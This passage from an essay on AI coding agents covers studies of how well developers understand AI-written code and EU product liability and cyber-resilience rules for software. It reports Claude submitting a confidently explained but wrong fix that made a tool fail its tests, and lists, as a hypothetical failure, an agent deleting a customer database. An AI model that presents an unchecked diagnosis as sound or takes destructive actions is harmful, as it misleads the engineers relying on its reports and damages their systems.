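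Oertel and colleagues also had participants search code they had never seen, which is closer to repairing an agent's code that nobody has read. The participants found 66.9% of the errors and took twice as long as with code they had written themselves. About 13% of the places they marked were not errors, compared with 2% in their own code. An engineer who makes the same mistake during an outage may change lines that were working.

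These experiments mostly used chat assistants, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. In the study, 54 students built a small web game with either the agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students who used the agent built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, the students who had used it did not do much better, apparently because their weaker understanding offset their better starting code.

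How people use AI seems to greatly affect how much they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four participants who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a trial of 211 people, where access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it. The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations.

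That is encouraging for people who want to learn, but agents appeal mainly because people can delegate work to them. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when programming with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

An agent can do the repair as well, and engineers have always had to fix code written by people who left long ago, but a repair is useful only if the diagnosis is right. An engineer at Trail of Bits had written a tool for detecting copied code, and it crashed for a user. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, rewrote the function, and submitted the fix with a detailed explanation. The engineer hadn't looked at the function for months and found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool now produced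 no output and failed its tests.

The real cause was two files in the user's project whose names differed only in capitalization, so the user's Mac treated them as the same file. The engineer found this after a few minutes of debugging, and also knew that the function could never call itself often enough to cause trouble. A current agent would probably run the tests before submitting its fix, but they could show only that the fix was wrong. A company that relies on agents for repairs could occasionally plant a fault in a test system and ask engineers to find it unaided, to check whether it still has people who can judge a diagnosis.

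### Who answers for a defect?

Hoare wrote that error rates have fallen dramatically across industry when whoever caused the errors, rather than the customer, bears their cost. An agent loses nothing when its code fails, so the company that releases it has to bear that cost.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on product liability, will increase manufacturers' liability for software. It treats software as a product and requires the manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so most defects in code wouldn't qualify. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

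The Directive makes no exception for code written by AI. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. According to the preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, this includes companies that provide AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or online. If a company sells an app that an agent wrote, the company is liable for it.

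Only some kinds of harm count, though.

| Failure | Kind of harm covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A medical app recommends a wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes | Personal injury |
| An update erases someone's family photos | Yes | Loss of private data |
| A bank charges wrong late fees | Apparently not | Lost money, without injury or damage to property or data |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No | Only people can claim, and not for data used professionally |

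The Directive is fairly demanding for the harms it covers. A manufacturer can't avoid liability because the product was safe when first sold if the problem came from a later software update or from the lack of a safety update it could have supplied. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if one seems likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, or if the company withholds relevant evidence, which for agent-written code might include the agent's logs.

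One defence is that nobody could have discovered the problem given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is an objective standard, so a company could not use it merely because its own reviewers were too busy to read the code.

EU countries have to write these rules into national law by 9 December, and many were late. In late summer, only three of the 27 members had finished, and five had made no publicly known progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria's government still had no bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to bring back a proposal for separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*,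 2026).

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, makes understanding the code more urgent because it leaves manufacturers little time to start reading it after they learn that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours from that point to give an early warning and 72 hours to submit a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

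Contracts cover much of what product liability leaves out. If the bank promised its customers three days' grace, it owes them a refund whether a person or an AI agent wrote the faulty code. If the bank bought the software, its contract with the supplier determines how much of the cost it can recover. A claim against the company that made the coding agent would probably also depend on a contract, since the agent is a tool for making the software, not part of it.

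Individual programmers rarely face legal claims like these, and most countries don't license them as they do doctors. Hoare relied instead on the sense of personal responsibility in experienced teams, which AI may weaken. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students who used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for the others. The lower figure may simply be an honest estimate, but people probably take less care over work they don't consider theirs. A company can respond by naming a person for each change who must be able to explain it and be contacted when it fails. That person also needs time to read the change.
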